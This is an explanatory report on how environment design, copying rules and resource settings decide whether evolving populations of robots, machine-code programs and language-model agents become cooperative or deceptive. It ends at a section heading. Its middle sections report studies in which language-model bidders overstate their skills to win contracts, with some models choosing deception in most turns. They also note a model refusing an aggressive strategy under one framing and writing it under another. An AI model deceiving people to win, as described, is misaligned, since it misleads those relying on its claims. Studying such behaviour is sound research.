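# How environment design shapes whether evolving populations of agents develop cooperation or deception

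## What evolves in these experiments, and what counts as cooperation or deception

Researchers can study how social behaviour evolves by letting a population of artificial agents reproduce, vary and compete, and observing which behaviour spreads. Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, did this with simulated robots that could shine a blue light while they searched for food. When each colony consisted of identical robots and the most successful colonies supplied the parents, the robots evolved to mark food or warn of poison. When each colony consisted of unrelated robots and the most successful individuals supplied the parents, the robots evolved to light up far from the food, where the light would draw competitors away from it.

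The robots' hardware was the same in both cases, but two environment parameters differed: which robots shared a colony, and whose genes went into the next generation. Environment parameters are settings that the experimenter fixes in advance, and other examples are the food supply, the size of a group and the size of a fine. The agents also differ a lot between experiments, and have included fixed strategies in a simple game, controllers for robots, machine-code programs and, lately, prompts for language models. This report examines how far the settings decide whether agents in such populations end up helping, exploiting or misleading one another. Most of the results rest on a few ideas from evolutionary biology and game theory.

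### Variation, inheritance and selection

A population evolves when its members differ, copies resemble their originals, and some members leave more copies than others because of how they behave. The robots evolved through changes to a 240-bit string that set the strength of 30 connections between a robot's sensors and its outputs (two tracks and the light), with 8 bits per connection. To make a new string, the program took the strings of two parents, occasionally spliced them, and mutated each bit with a probability of 0.01, an average of 2.4 mutations per string. A mutation is any change introduced during copying. In a population of language-model agents, it might be a reworded prompt.

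Selection determines whose strings the program copies, based on fitness. In biology, fitness is roughly the number of offspring an organism leaves, but in a simulation it is usually a score the experimenter defines, and the number of offspring depends on that score. For example, Floreano and colleagues gave a robot one point for every twentieth of a second it spent at the food and took one away for every twentieth of a second at the poison.

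An experimenter can also select parents without scoring them. Reggia, Schulz and colleagues (2001), in *Conditions Enabling the Evolution of Inter-Agent Signaling in an Artificial World*, built a grid on which agents look for food and run from predators, and two bits determine whether an agent uses food signals and predator signals. In some runs the program drew ten candidates and made parents of the two with the largest food reserves. In others it drew only two and made both parents regardless of their reserves, so selection depended only on survival, which Reggia and colleagues call "implicit fitness". Neither kind of fitness measures merit, since a robot that scores well may have got its food by pushing its neighbours away from it.

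Strategies can evolve without genes, because they also spread when agents imitate one another or pass on instructions. This is cultural evolution, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) uses the same equations for it as for genetic evolution. *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "self-evolution" for a different process, in which a language model reads the record of a bidding session and rewrites its own instructions, and no agent replaces another. An agent that revises its own prompt draws on what the model has already learned about winning an argument, whereas selection can change a population without any member learning anything. A result about one process is therefore only weak evidence about the other.

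### Why cooperation shrinks when partners meet at random

Cooperation, defined broadly enough to cover all these experiments, is behaviour that benefits others at some loss or forgone gain to the agent. The loss can be easy to miss. Shining the blue light did not directly harm a robot, but only eight of the ten robots in a colony could fit around the food at once, so a robot that signalled where the food was risked losing its place.

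Game theorists strip this down to the donation game. A cooperator pays a cost *c*, and its partner gains a larger benefit *b*. A defector pays nothing and gives nothing. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, an agent's payoff from one meeting is:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2 | −1 |
| **Agent defects** | 3 | 0 |

In the donation game, an agent earns one point more by defecting, whatever its partner does, but two defectors get nothing, while two cooperators get 2 points each. The game is therefore a social dilemma, in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if all do so. It is a simple version of the best-known social dilemma, the prisoner's dilemma, which *Transforming the Dilemma* (Taylor and Nowak, 2007) defines by a ranking of four payoffs. From highest to lowest, they are the temptation to defect on a cooperator (3 in the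 table), the reward for mutual cooperation (2), the punishment for mutual defection (0), and the "sucker's payoff" for cooperating with a defector (−1).

In a well-mixed population, these agents meet partners at random, and a share *x* of them cooperate. A cooperator always pays 1 and has probability *x* of meeting another cooperator and receiving 3, so it earns 3*x* − 1 on average. A defector has the same chance of receiving 3 but pays nothing, so it earns 3*x* on average. If 90 per cent of the population cooperates, cooperators earn 1.7 and defectors 2.7. If 10 per cent does, cooperators earn −0.7 and defectors 0.3. The gap is 1, the cost of helping, at every value of *x*. Cooperators therefore always leave fewer copies than defectors, and their share shrinks until none remain.

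As this continues, the population's average payoff, 2*x*, falls from near 2, when almost everyone cooperates, to 0. Nowak (2006) concludes more generally in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* that selection in a well-mixed population steadily lowers average fitness, and that cooperation cannot establish itself there without help.

The replicator equation gives the speed of the decline. The mathematicians Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker introduced it in 1978, and Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, derive it from the assumption that each strategy's share grows, per head, at a rate equal to its own payoff minus the population's average payoff. For the cooperators:

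d*x*/d*t* = *x* × (cooperators' payoff − average payoff)

Putting in 3*x* − 1 and 2*x* gives:

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(3*x* − 1 − 2*x*) = −*x*(1 − *x*)

The right-hand side is negative whenever both types are present. Solving the equation shows that the ratio of cooperators to defectors falls by a factor of *e* (about 2.72) in each unit of time. A population that starts with 99 cooperators to every defector reaches an even split at about *t* = 4.6, and has 99 defectors to every cooperator by about *t* = 9.2. The decline is slow at first, because there are few defectors to multiply, and fastest when the two types are equally common.

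The equation assumes an infinitely large population with random meetings and no mutation, while simulated populations are often in the hundreds or low thousands. Cooperators do slightly worse in a finite population because they cannot be their own partners. From the formulas Nowak gives for a population of *N* agents, the defectors' advantage works out to *c* + *b*/(*N* − 1), or 1.33 in a population of ten and 1.003 in a population of a thousand. The equation also omits drift. In a small population, chance differences in who leaves offspring can occasionally carry a worse strategy to fixation.

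A related concept is the evolutionarily stable strategy, one that no rare alternative can displace once it is common. It describes where evolution can settle, but not how fast a population gets there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the test that the biologist John Maynard Smith proposed. The common strategy must earn more against itself than the newcomer earns against it. If those two payoffs tie, the common strategy must earn more against the newcomer than the newcomer earns against itself. Defection passes on the first condition, because a defector earns 0 against another defector while a cooperator earns −1. Cooperation fails, because a cooperator earns 2 against another cooperator while a defector earns 3.

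This test is strict, and researchers sometimes use the term without applying it. Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, but their agents make only one revision, after one session, and the researchers did not introduce a few honest bidders into a population of deceptive ones to see whether the honest bidders would spread.

Taylor and Nowak point out that giving something up to benefit someone else can also create a snowdrift game instead of a prisoner's dilemma. In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck behind the same drift, and each would rather shovel alone than stay there all night. Cooperators do well in this game when they are rare, and they coexist with defectors without any special mechanism. So cooperation that survives in a simulation is a puzzle only if the payoffs have the prisoner's-dilemma ranking, which researchers have to measure when the simulated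 world includes food, bodies and collisions.

Every environment parameter works by changing these payoffs. A fine of 1.5 for each act of defection reduces the defector's payoff from 3*x* to 3*x* − 1.5, which is below the cooperator's 3*x* − 1 at any *x*. Pairing agents with their own type more often instead changes how likely each type is to receive help. Suppose an agent meets its own type a fraction *r* of the time and a random partner otherwise. A cooperator's chance of receiving help rises to *r* + (1 − *r*)*x*, and a defector's drops to (1 − *r*)*x*. The cooperator's advantage is then 3*r* − 1, which is positive when *r* exceeds one third. In general, *r* must exceed *c*/*b*, a condition known as Hamilton's rule.

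Taylor and Nowak analyzed five mechanisms, including repeated meetings, reputation and competition between groups, and found that each amounts to a new payoff table. For robots and language models, nobody can write the table down beforehand, but the comparison is still between what an agent earns by behaving in some way, given the agents it interacts with and the scoring rule, and what it would have earned by behaving otherwise.

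### Two senses of deception

Deception requires a receiver whose response depends on what it perceives, and a sender that gains when that response is wrong. A defector in the donation game does not mislead its partner, because the partner has no information to act on and would have made the same choice about whether to donate anyway.

Biologists mostly define deception by its function. *A framework for understanding post-detection deception in predator–prey interactions* describes it as passing misleading or distorted information to a perceiver, to the deceiver's benefit. One of its examples is the bolas spider, which lures moths with the scent of female moths. The spider fits this definition even though it presumably has no views about what moths believe. *Receivers Limit the Prevalence of Deception in Humans*, a study of footballers who dive, uses a similar definition and treats intention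 as something that human deceivers may add.

In the intentional sense, an agent represents how things are and acts so that another agent will take them to be otherwise. *Catch me if you can*, a study of dodging in wild mice, summarises a four-level scale by the behavioural scientist Robert Mitchell that runs from one sense to the other. The first level is fixed mimicry, such as petals with spots that look like female flies. The second is automatic reactions to a stimulus, such as a mouse freezing at the smell of a predator, and the third is behaviour that an animal has learned because it was rewarded. Only at the fourth level does the animal act in order to deceive. Evolved robots belong near the bottom of this scale, while it is an open question whether language models belong on the third level or the fourth.

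"Deception" without an adjective is best read as functional deception, which is broader than intentional deception and can be tested directly in a simulation. Functional deception is behaviour that spreads or benefits the agent because it leads others to respond as if something false were true. This definition excludes mere errors. A first-generation robot with random wiring flashes its light all over the arena, and some of the flashes send other robots the wrong way, but that effect has not caused the flashing to spread. A language model that garbles its own CV also produces a falsehood by accident. If the false claims then win contracts, and winning determines what the agent does next, their accidental origin no longer rules out functional deception, though it still matters for intentional deception.

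A sender can mislead a receiver only if the receiver already has some reason to respond, and that reason often begins as a cue. Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, distinguish cues, which an agent gives off inadvertently, from signals, which selection has shaped because of their effect on those who perceive them. When they forced robots to flash blue light at random, the light still became densest near the food because the robots gathered there. This made the light a useful cue, and the robots evolved to follow it.

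Once receivers respond to a signal, dishonest senders can exploit that response without eliminating it. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* describes a mating game in which high-quality males always send a costly signal and low-quality males sometimes send it too. A female gains 2 from mating with a high-quality male, 0 from mating with a low-quality one and 1 from declining. On average, she does at least as well by responding to the signal as by declining if no more than half the males who send it are bluffing. Bluffing therefore works only when enough of the other senders are high-quality.

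### Three cases

The robot that lights up away from food meets the functional definition of deception. Blue light had been associated with food, robots had evolved to approach it, and a robot that shines it elsewhere reduces crowding around the food. Floreano and colleagues offer this history as a potential explanation. Some support comes from the fall in attraction to blue light over the last 200 generations, which one would expect if following the light no longer benefited robots. The robot doesn't meet the intentional definition, because its controller is a single layer of connections from ten inputs to three outputs, and no part of it could represent what another robot believes.

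The robot that goes dark beside food is a closer call. When Mitri and colleagues let the flashing evolve among competitors, the robots came to flash less near food than elsewhere. The researchers call this concealing or suppressing information. The magazine version was National Geographic's *Robots evolve to deceive one another*. The researchers' wording is better. For silence to deceive, somebody has to read something into it, as soldiers read safety into the silence of a sentry. Mitri and colleagues measured how strongly robots approached blue light, and found that they went on being mildly drawn to it. Since robots still crowded around the food, the light was still a faint but true guide. Nothing in those measurements shows robots taking darkness to mean "no food here". (Going dark does count as a signal, oddly enough, because it evolved through its effect on onlookers, even though the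 effect is to tell them less.)

*Deception as a Derived Function of Language* draws the line elsewhere, treating concealment as the typical form of tactical deception in primates. It cites a chimpanzee that heard a challenger coming up behind it and worked its lips until its fear grin was gone before turning round. That example also passes the stricter test, because a rival takes the absence of a grin to mean that the animal is not afraid.

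The bidder that overstates its skills is the hardest case to classify. In the contests that Ying and colleagues ran, two language-model agents compete for a contract, and a third model picks the winner from their public statements. Each bidder's prompt privately describes its real abilities, so claiming a skill it lacks is evidence of intent that no robot can provide. The paper also defines deception by intent, but its measure does not separate lies from mistakes. Its "deception rate" is the share of sessions in which an agent makes at least one false statement, as judged by another language model.

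Ying and colleagues try to close this gap by classifying the agents' written reflections by intent. When not steered towards honesty or deceit, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro explicitly chose deception in 80 per cent of turns and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Preview did so in 60 per cent. This is decent evidence of intent, but a model's account of its reasons is also text it generated, so it may not be accurate.

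It is harder to show that the bidder deceives in the functional sense, at least at the start. Before any revision, and with no mention of deception in their instructions, the agents told at least one falsehood in 84 to 94 per cent of single-round sessions and won no more than 10 per cent of them. Success in the contest did not produce those falsehoods. The bidder deceives in the functional sense, as the robot that lights up in the wrong place does, only if its false claims raise its win rate, and testing this requires a comparison with honest bids.

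### Where the field came from

The idea that the best behaviour depends on what others are doing entered biology before game theory existed. In 1930, R. A. Fisher argued that many species produce equal numbers of males and females because parents who produce more of the rarer sex have more grandchildren, which corrects any imbalance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy dates evolutionary game theory from that argument. Richard Lewontin first explicitly applied game theory to evolution in 1961, and a 1973 paper by Maynard Smith and George Price on animal conflict popularized the concept of an evolutionarily stable strategy.

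Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited other researchers to submit strategies for a computer tournament of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and he played every entry against every other for 200 rounds. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move, won both this tournament and a second one. Axelrod also ran an "ecological" version in which each strategy's share of the population depended on its score in the previous generation. This version had selection but no mutation, and strategies that were never the first to defect came to dominate.

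Axelrod's entrants wrote their strategies by hand and competed in an abstract game. Artificial-life researchers put agents into simulated worlds where they could starve or be killed by predators, as in the grid that Reggia and colleagues built. Evolutionary roboticists gave agents bodies, first in physics simulations and sometimes later in hardware. Floreano and colleagues loaded an evolved genome into real robots, which behaved as the simulated ones had. The newest agents are language models, which have already learned how people bargain, help and bluff from an enormous amount of human writing, whereas first-generation robots could not yet drive towards food.

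## Choosing the agents and the rule that copies them

Robots, programs and prompts all evolve through the same loop. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, ran it on 512 agents whose strategies large language models (LLMs) had written. It went like this:

1. Create a population. Each agent has two "genes": which of three language models wrote its strategy, and which attitude the prompt asked for, Collective or Selfish.
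2. Let the agents interact. The program puts them at random into groups of 4 or 64, and each group plays a 20-round game. In one of the games, every member either keeps a unit of money or pays it into a pot, which the program doubles and divides equally.
3. Score them. An agent's score is its total payoff from four games, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.
4. Choose parents and copy them. Each agent compares its score with that of one other agent, drawn at random, and may take over that agent's genes.
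5. Mutate. Each gene has a 0.25 per cent chance of changing to a random alternative, which comes to two or three mutations per generation in the whole population.
6. Repeat. The researchers ran 2,000 generations, and did so 100 times for each game and group size.

The designer has the most freedom in the first step, which determines what kind of agent can evolve, and in the fourth, which determines which agents get copied. Either choice can produce cooperation or selfishness that an observer might wrongly attribute to the environment.

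### What the agents are made of

Fixed strategies, such as tit-for-tat, are the easiest agents to understand. The payoff table gives every score, so a researcher can often calculate the outcome exactly and trace the reason for it. But a population of fixed strategies can only adopt behaviour that the designer listed, and the list may favour one result. García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, make this criticism of the well-known list of always cooperate, tit-for-tat and always defect. Two of these three strategies cooperate fully with their own kind, so a population that drifted among them by chance would be fully cooperative two-thirds of the time. García and Traulsen used all eight strategies that depend only on the partner's last move. Only two of those eight cooperate fully with their own kind, so chance alone would produce full cooperation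 a quarter of the time.

Leaving nasty strategies off the list doesn't necessarily help either. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* reports a simulation that excluded extortionate strategies, which claim more than an equal share of the gains from cooperation. The average payoff fell at every population size, because extortioners help populations escape mutual defection. Designers can avoid hand-picking strategies by drawing them from a much larger set. In *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints*, everyone starts as an unconditional defector, and each new strategy comes at random from all those that remember one round. Cooperation then has to arise without the designer introducing it, although strategies with longer memories still can't appear.

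With neural controllers, the designer doesn't list the possible behaviours. The robots of Floreano and colleagues evolved to shine their lights away from food, although nobody had specified that behaviour. This shows that misleading signals can arise from parts that had no signalling function to begin with. The designer still chose the sensors and outputs, though, and a robot with one blue light can mislead others only with that light. It is also hard to work out a strategy from a table of connection strengths, so Mitri and colleagues had to measure how strongly the robots approached blue light. A controller may also come to depend on quirks of the simulator, so it matters that Floreano and colleagues saw the same behaviour in real robots.

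Self-copying machine code lets copying itself evolve. The approach goes back to Tierra, a shared computer memory in which parasitic programs arose spontaneously, and to Avida, which rewarded programs for their computations. *Tapes Together Strong* (Jha, Cicala and colleagues, 2026) starts with 32-byte strings of random code and no command for replication, so a program reproduces only if it contains instructions that write its own bytes over its partner's. No outside rule copies the programs, so the behaviour that evolves can't be attributed to one. But the behaviour is harder to classify, because even a program that the paper counts as cooperative, one that doesn't steal energy while it replicates, still reproduces by overwriting its partner.

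Language-model agents can negotiate, plan and explain themselves from the first generation. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave every agent the same model and varied only the system prompt, the standing instructions it reads before each task. The inherited material is therefore plain English, which is much easier to interpret than 240 bits. One evolved prompt, for example, began "You are a silent calculator".

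The drawback is that these agents already have behavioral tendencies before selection begins. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The "neutral" strategies behaved much like the cooperative ones, and cooperated with one another in almost every round. Claude often refused to write an aggressive strategy when the game was presented as a story about academics who could hide their findings from a colleague, but complied when the researchers changed the setting to commercial engineering.

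Language models have also been trained on text about the famous games, and they may play the game they recognise instead of responding to the situation they are given. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) tested models on realistic stories with the structure of a prisoner's dilemma or of Chicken (another name for the snowdrift game). When explicit payoffs were added to the stories, the share of choices that were best for everyone together fell by 10.6 percentage points, averaged over 14 models. Most of the models defected when given 490 prisoner's dilemmas as bare payoffs. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) covers a similar test, in which describing the same payoff table in neutral, moral or risk-related wording affected cooperation.

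Researchers sometimes disguise the game so that models are less likely to recognise it. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) suggests offering a choice between "yellow" and "blue", with no hint of game theory. A disguise may not be enough, because when Willis and colleagues presented the dilemma as trade talks and similar stories in 2025, both models still wrote recognisably game-theoretic strategies. Cooperation in the first generation of a population of language-model agents is therefore mostly evidence about the model's training, and the environment's effect has to be inferred from how behaviour changes over later generations.

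A compromise is to have the language model write a whole strategy in advance and then turn it into code. Models often play badly when they choose move by move, and can miss even simple patterns, such as an opponent who copies their moves. Writing the strategy in advance also takes one round of queries instead of a query for every move, so Willis and colleagues could use 9,216 strategies in the 2026 study. A person can also read each strategy before running it.

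Those agents, however, inherit only a label that names a model and an attitude (Selfish or Collective). The program then draws a strategy at random from the matching set, so evolution can shift the population among the six combinations, but it can't improve a strategy or invent one. The labels are also imperfect. In a game about harvesting a shared resource, prompts that used the word "collective" led all three models to produce strategies closer to the Selfish set than to the rest of the Collective set.

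Evolving the code itself avoids that limit. In *Beyond Static Evaluation* (2026), each agent is a Python file of 500 to 1,700 lines, and a language model rewrites the parent's file based on the parent's results against each opponent. Unlike random mutations, these rewrites are aimed at improving the strategy, so some of the progress happens before selection.

### How the program picks parents

The simplest copying rule is to keep the top scorers. In the donor-game experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, as Pilgrim and colleagues describe it, the better half of the agents survives each generation. Pilgrim and colleagues drew each parent at random from the five most profitable of about 20 agents. Only rank matters under such rules. With a top-five cutoff, the fifth agent is as likely to have offspring as the first, while the sixth has none, even if it scored only slightly lower or was unlucky.

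Copying agents in proportion to their scores takes the size of a lead into account. In the Wright–Fisher process, which Traulsen and Hauert (2008) review in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, every agent produces a large number of offspring in proportion to its fitness, and the next generation is a random sample of them. If fitness is the agent's score, an agent that scores 2 is twice as likely to be a given newcomer's parent as one that scores 1. If the designer gives every agent 10 extra points, the scores become 12 and 11, and the better agent is only about 9% more likely to be the parent. A large flat bonus therefore weakens selection, perhaps without the designer intending it. Negative scores are also a problem, because an agent can't have a negative chance of reproducing.

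The Moran process, which the statistician Patrick Moran proposed in 1958, makes one replacement at a time. The 2025 experiment by Willis and colleagues used 12 agents, each with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude. Each agent played 1,000 rounds against every other agent. The program then picked one agent to clone, with a probability proportional to its total payoff, and replaced a randomly chosen agent with the clone. It repeated this until all 12 had the same attitude. There was no mutation, so an attitude that died out never came back.

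Results from this process are easy to misread because an attitude would sometimes take over the population even if behaviour made no difference, with a probability equal to its starting share. When eight of the 12 agents started out aggressive, ChatGPT-4o's default strategies ended in an all-aggressive population in 66 per cent of runs. That is close to aggression's starting share of 67 per cent, so aggression had no net advantage. When the attitudes started in equal numbers, aggression took over in only 14 per cent of runs, well below the expected third.

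Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, repeated the procedure with four newer models. When populations started evenly split, cooperation was the most common outcome in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. The highest aggressive share was 77 per cent, for one version of Gemini 2.5 Flash in games where one move in ten flipped by accident. That population started two-thirds aggressive, so the aggressive share rose by only about 10 points.

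Pairwise imitation is the rule in the fourth step of the loop above. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, analysed it with a formula that physicists use for particles at different temperatures. An agent compares itself with another and copies it with this probability:

1 / (1 + exp(−β × payoff gap))

The payoff gap is the other agent's payoff minus that of the agent deciding whether to copy, and β is the strength of selection. With a gap of 0.2 and β = 1, exp(−0.2) is 0.82, so the probability of copying is 1/1.82, or 0.55. With β = 10, exp(−2) is 0.14, and the probability is 0.88. Agents sometimes copy a worse performer. If the other agent's payoff is 0.2 lower, the probability is 0.45 with β = 1 and 0.12 with β = 10. At β = 0 the probability is always 0.5, and at a very high β the agent almost always ends up with the better strategy, even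 when the payoffs differ only slightly.

The effect of β depends on the scale of the payoffs. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) points out that only the product of the two matters, so multiplying every payoff by ten has the same effect as multiplying β by ten. In their 2026 study, Willis and colleagues scaled scores to between 0 and 1 and set β to 1, so even an agent with the lowest possible score would copy one with a perfect score only 73 per cent of the time.

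Whether people imitate in this way is hard to test. *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments Does Not Promote Cooperation in Social Networks* compares several rules with the choices of human players. About 75 per cent of choices matched the last move of the player's highest-scoring neighbour, but this is not good evidence that players copied that neighbour. The highest-scoring neighbour had nearly always defected, so a player who defected for any reason would usually have matched.

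### Selection strength, population size and mutation

Small advantages add up over many comparisons. Traulsen and colleagues give an example in which 20 agents all play a prisoner's dilemma against one another, and a defector always finishes 21 points ahead of a cooperator. At β = 0.01, a cooperator that compares itself with a defector copies it 55 per cent of the time. If half the population cooperates at the start, Traulsen and colleagues' formula gives cooperators an 11 per cent chance of taking over, compared with 50 per cent if payoffs didn't matter. At β = 0.1, a cooperator that makes the same comparison copies the defector 89 per cent of the time, and the cooperators' chance of taking over drops below one in a billion.

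A larger population has a similar effect, because luck evens out over more comparisons. 200 agents with the 55 per cent figure give the same result as 20 agents with the 89 per cent figure. Drift therefore matters most in small populations. A single mutant with no advantage eventually takes over a population of *N* with probability 1/*N*, which is 5 per cent for 20 agents and 0.2 per cent for 512. Chance also eliminates lineages, so a population that descends from a few ancestors hasn't necessarily been under selection. When Pilgrim and colleagues replaced two of their 20 agents at random in each round, an average of only 6.7 founding lineages were left after 25 rounds.

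Willis and colleagues tested how much β mattered in their 2026 study. These are the results for groups of four, with welfare running from 0 for the worst possible total payoff to 100 for the best:

| β | Chance of copying an agent 0.2 ahead | Collective agents, public goods game | Collective agents, shared-resource game | Welfare, shared-resource game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.51 | 53% | 61% | 83 |
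| 1 | 0.55 | 40% | 56% | 91 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 18% | 12% | 94 |

Mutation alone would keep the Collective share at about 50 per cent, so the public goods figure for β = 0.25 is close to what very weak selection would produce. Stronger selection favoured Selfish agents in both games. In the shared-resource game, though, welfare rose as the Collective share fell, so the labels alone were a poor guide to welfare. Selection had left 87 per cent of the population using Gemini's Selfish strategies, which do well in small groups even when everyone uses them.

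The findings of this study seem to conflict with Zúñiga Bolívar's. In groups of 64, Selfish agents dominated all three games, whereas cooperation usually won in the 12-agent Moran process. Zúñiga Bolívar asks whether the copying rule or the population size explains the difference, but the game is at least as plausible an explanation. In a repeated two-player game, an agent can respond to a defector by defecting against it, while in an anonymous group of 64 that response harms everyone. The 2026 data offer some support for this explanation. With the same copying rule and the same 512 agents, the Collective share in the public goods game was 40 per cent in groups of four and 11 per cent in groups of 64. Isolating the effect of the copying rule would require running both rules on the same game.

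The mutation rate determines how mixed the population is. If mutations are rare enough, each new strategy takes over or dies out before the next one appears, so nearly all the time everybody plays the same strategy. Assuming rare mutations makes the mathematics much easier, but it can overstate how well cooperation does. In *Chromodynamics of Cooperation in Finite Populations*, agents carry coloured tags and cooperators help only those with their own colour. Cooperation can survive by shifting to a colour that no defector has yet. Frequent mutation prevents this by keeping defectors present in every colour, although cooperation can still evolve if the benefit of help is large enough compared with what the helper loses.

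The mutations allowed also affect which strategy wins. García and Traulsen found that tit-for-tat won over a wide range of selection strengths when any of the eight strategies could mutate into any other. They then wrote each strategy as three bits (the first move, the reply to cooperation and the reply to defection) and let each mutation flip only one bit. With this change, constant defection beat tit-for-tat at a much lower selection strength. They also show that if mutation towards a strategy is common enough relative to mutation away from it, this can make up for any disadvantage the strategy has in the game, as long as selection isn't infinitely strong. Suppose mutations are rare, and a lone defector is 100 times as likely to take over a population of cooperators as a lone cooperator is to take over a population of defectors. If mutation turns defectors into cooperators more than 100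 times as often as the reverse, the population will still spend most of its time cooperating.

A language model used as the mutation operator may tend to make prompts longer, politer or more careful each time it rewrites them. After 20 rewrites, the effect of that tendency can be mistaken for adaptation.

### Genes, imitation and self-revision

For simple agents, genetic and cultural evolution often differ only in interpretation. Traulsen and Hauert note that the replicator equation follows whether agents reproduce at a rate proportional to fitness or imitate better performers with a probability proportional to the expected gain.

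Language-model agents copy strategies imperfectly, so a strategy's payoff only partly determines whether it spreads. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) studies both rule-based and language-model agents. The rule-based agents copy the numerical settings of agents with higher payoffs, with small random changes. The language-model agents propose norms in words, observe how others have fared and vote, and the winning norm goes to everyone. Besides payoffs, a norm's spread then depends on the models' biases, the wording of the prompt and how faithfully each agent carries the norm into the next round.

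Like Ying and colleagues, other researchers use the word "evolution" for self-revision, in which an agent rewrites its own instructions after feedback. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) defines a self-evolving agent as one that repeatedly modifies its own components in a closed loop, and *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) uses "evolution" for learning from rewards, learning from demonstrations and population-based methods.

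The shared name can mislead readers about how a behaviour became common and which results apply. If all the agents run on the same model, they may all respond to the same feedback with the same rewrite, so a useless habit can become universal in one step without beating any rivals. Results about takeover and stability don't apply to that process, because no agent replaces another.

Self-revision and selection, though they share a name, can also go wrong in different ways. Self-revision requires an agent that can interpret feedback and change its approach, so a model that is unwilling to lie might decline to rewrite itself as a liar. Selection doesn't require either ability. The agents in Pilgrim and colleagues' market had no memory and never learned how payment worked, yet their population changed with the payment rule. If honest agents sometimes make mistakes that happen to be rewarded,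 selection can multiply the agents that make them most often.

Some systems combine selection with self-modification. *The View from Nowhere* (2026) describes agents that modify themselves while a program selects parents from the growing collection of variants. A researcher could separate the two effects by picking parents at random and leaving self-modification on. Any change that then recurred across runs would come from self-modification.

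## Setting the supply and spread of resources

Once a designer has chosen the agents and the copying rule, the agents need something to live on. Researchers often describe this as a choice between scarcity and abundance, but "scarcity" can refer to four different settings:

- how much of the resource there is
- how evenly it is spread
- how it varies over time
- whether using it depletes it

Environments with the same average food supply can differ in several ways, each of which can change which behaviour spreads. Suppose 100 agents get an average of ten units of food each per day. Every agent could get ten, or half could get 20 and the rest nothing. The food could come every day, or in a glut followed by a famine. It could arrive whatever the agents do, or it could grow on a pasture that they can graze bare.

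### Stealing energy in a world of machine code

Jha and colleagues varied the amount of energy and its spread in their experiment with self-copying machine code. The population consists of 16,384 random 32-byte programs. In every round, each program receives 24 units of energy and the simulator joins it to a partner, making a 64-byte loop of memory. Both programs run on this loop, and each can read and overwrite the other's half. Every instruction uses one unit of energy. The program with more energy runs faster, so a program with 150 units whose partner has 50 executes three of every four instructions. The simulator then cuts the loop in two and returns both halves to the population. Unspent energy carries over, up to 255 units.

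An instruction called STEAL takes energy from the partner but wastes some of it. Jha and colleagues mostly set its efficiency at 0.8, so a program that takes 16 units gains only 12.8. Copying costs about 11 units, because the shortest replicator they could write by hand has 11 bytes. One meeting then changes a program's energy by these amounts:

| | Partner doesn't steal | Partner steals |
|---|---|---|
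| **Program doesn't steal** | 24 − 11 = 13 | 13 − 16 = −3 |
| **Program steals** | 13 + 12.8 = 25.8 | 13 + 12.8 − 16 = 9.8 |

These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. A program gains 12.8 units by stealing, whatever its partner does, but two programs that steal from each other end up with 9.8 each instead of 13. In the donation game's terms, a program that refrains from stealing gives up 12.8 units and saves its partner 16. The ratio of cost to benefit is 0.8, so by Hamilton's rule restraint would spread only if programs met their own type more than 80 per cent of the time, and with random partners stealing should take over.

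Self-copying programs emerged from the random bytes, but stealing became rare at every theft size in the main runs, even when programs were paired at random. It also became rare when programs could set the amount themselves. Mutations may have been breaking the STEAL instruction faster than selection could spread it, so Jha and colleagues also ran a version without mutation. They planted working replicators and STEAL instructions in a random population, at 1 per cent each, and the share of programs that stole stayed below 20 per cent.

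The payoff table is a poor guide here because it counts energy, whereas a program reproduces only if it finishes writing over its partner. Each theft of 16 units destroys 3.2 units, which slows both programs down, and larger thefts can leave the pair without enough energy to complete the copy. Suppose a program steals once for every byte it writes. At a theft size of 16, each byte takes 4.2 units of the pair's energy, so writing 11 bytes takes 46.2, just within the pair's income of 48. At a theft size of 32, it would take 81.4. In the runs without mutation, stealing did drop sharply between those two sizes.

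Starvation can't be the whole explanation, though. In another set of runs, Jha and colleagues shortened STEAL from two bytes to one, which made it easier to evolve, and varied both its size and its efficiency. These were the average shares of programs that stole:

| Theft size | 4 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Share that stole** | 11% | 17% | 31% | 8% | 23% | 30% |

Starvation was probably not the main restraint on theft. If it were, the share of programs that steal should fall at large theft sizes and stay low, but it recovers after 24. Efficiency also made little difference, with 21 per cent of programs stealing at an efficiency of 0.25 and 20 per cent at 0.95. By the same arithmetic, a program that wastes three-quarters of what it takes would starve the pair at any theft size above about 4.5, while one that wastes 5 per cent wouldn't do so at any size in the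 table. The arithmetic is approximate because it ignores saved energy, but a difference that large should have affected how many programs stole.

### How the order of copying changes the winner

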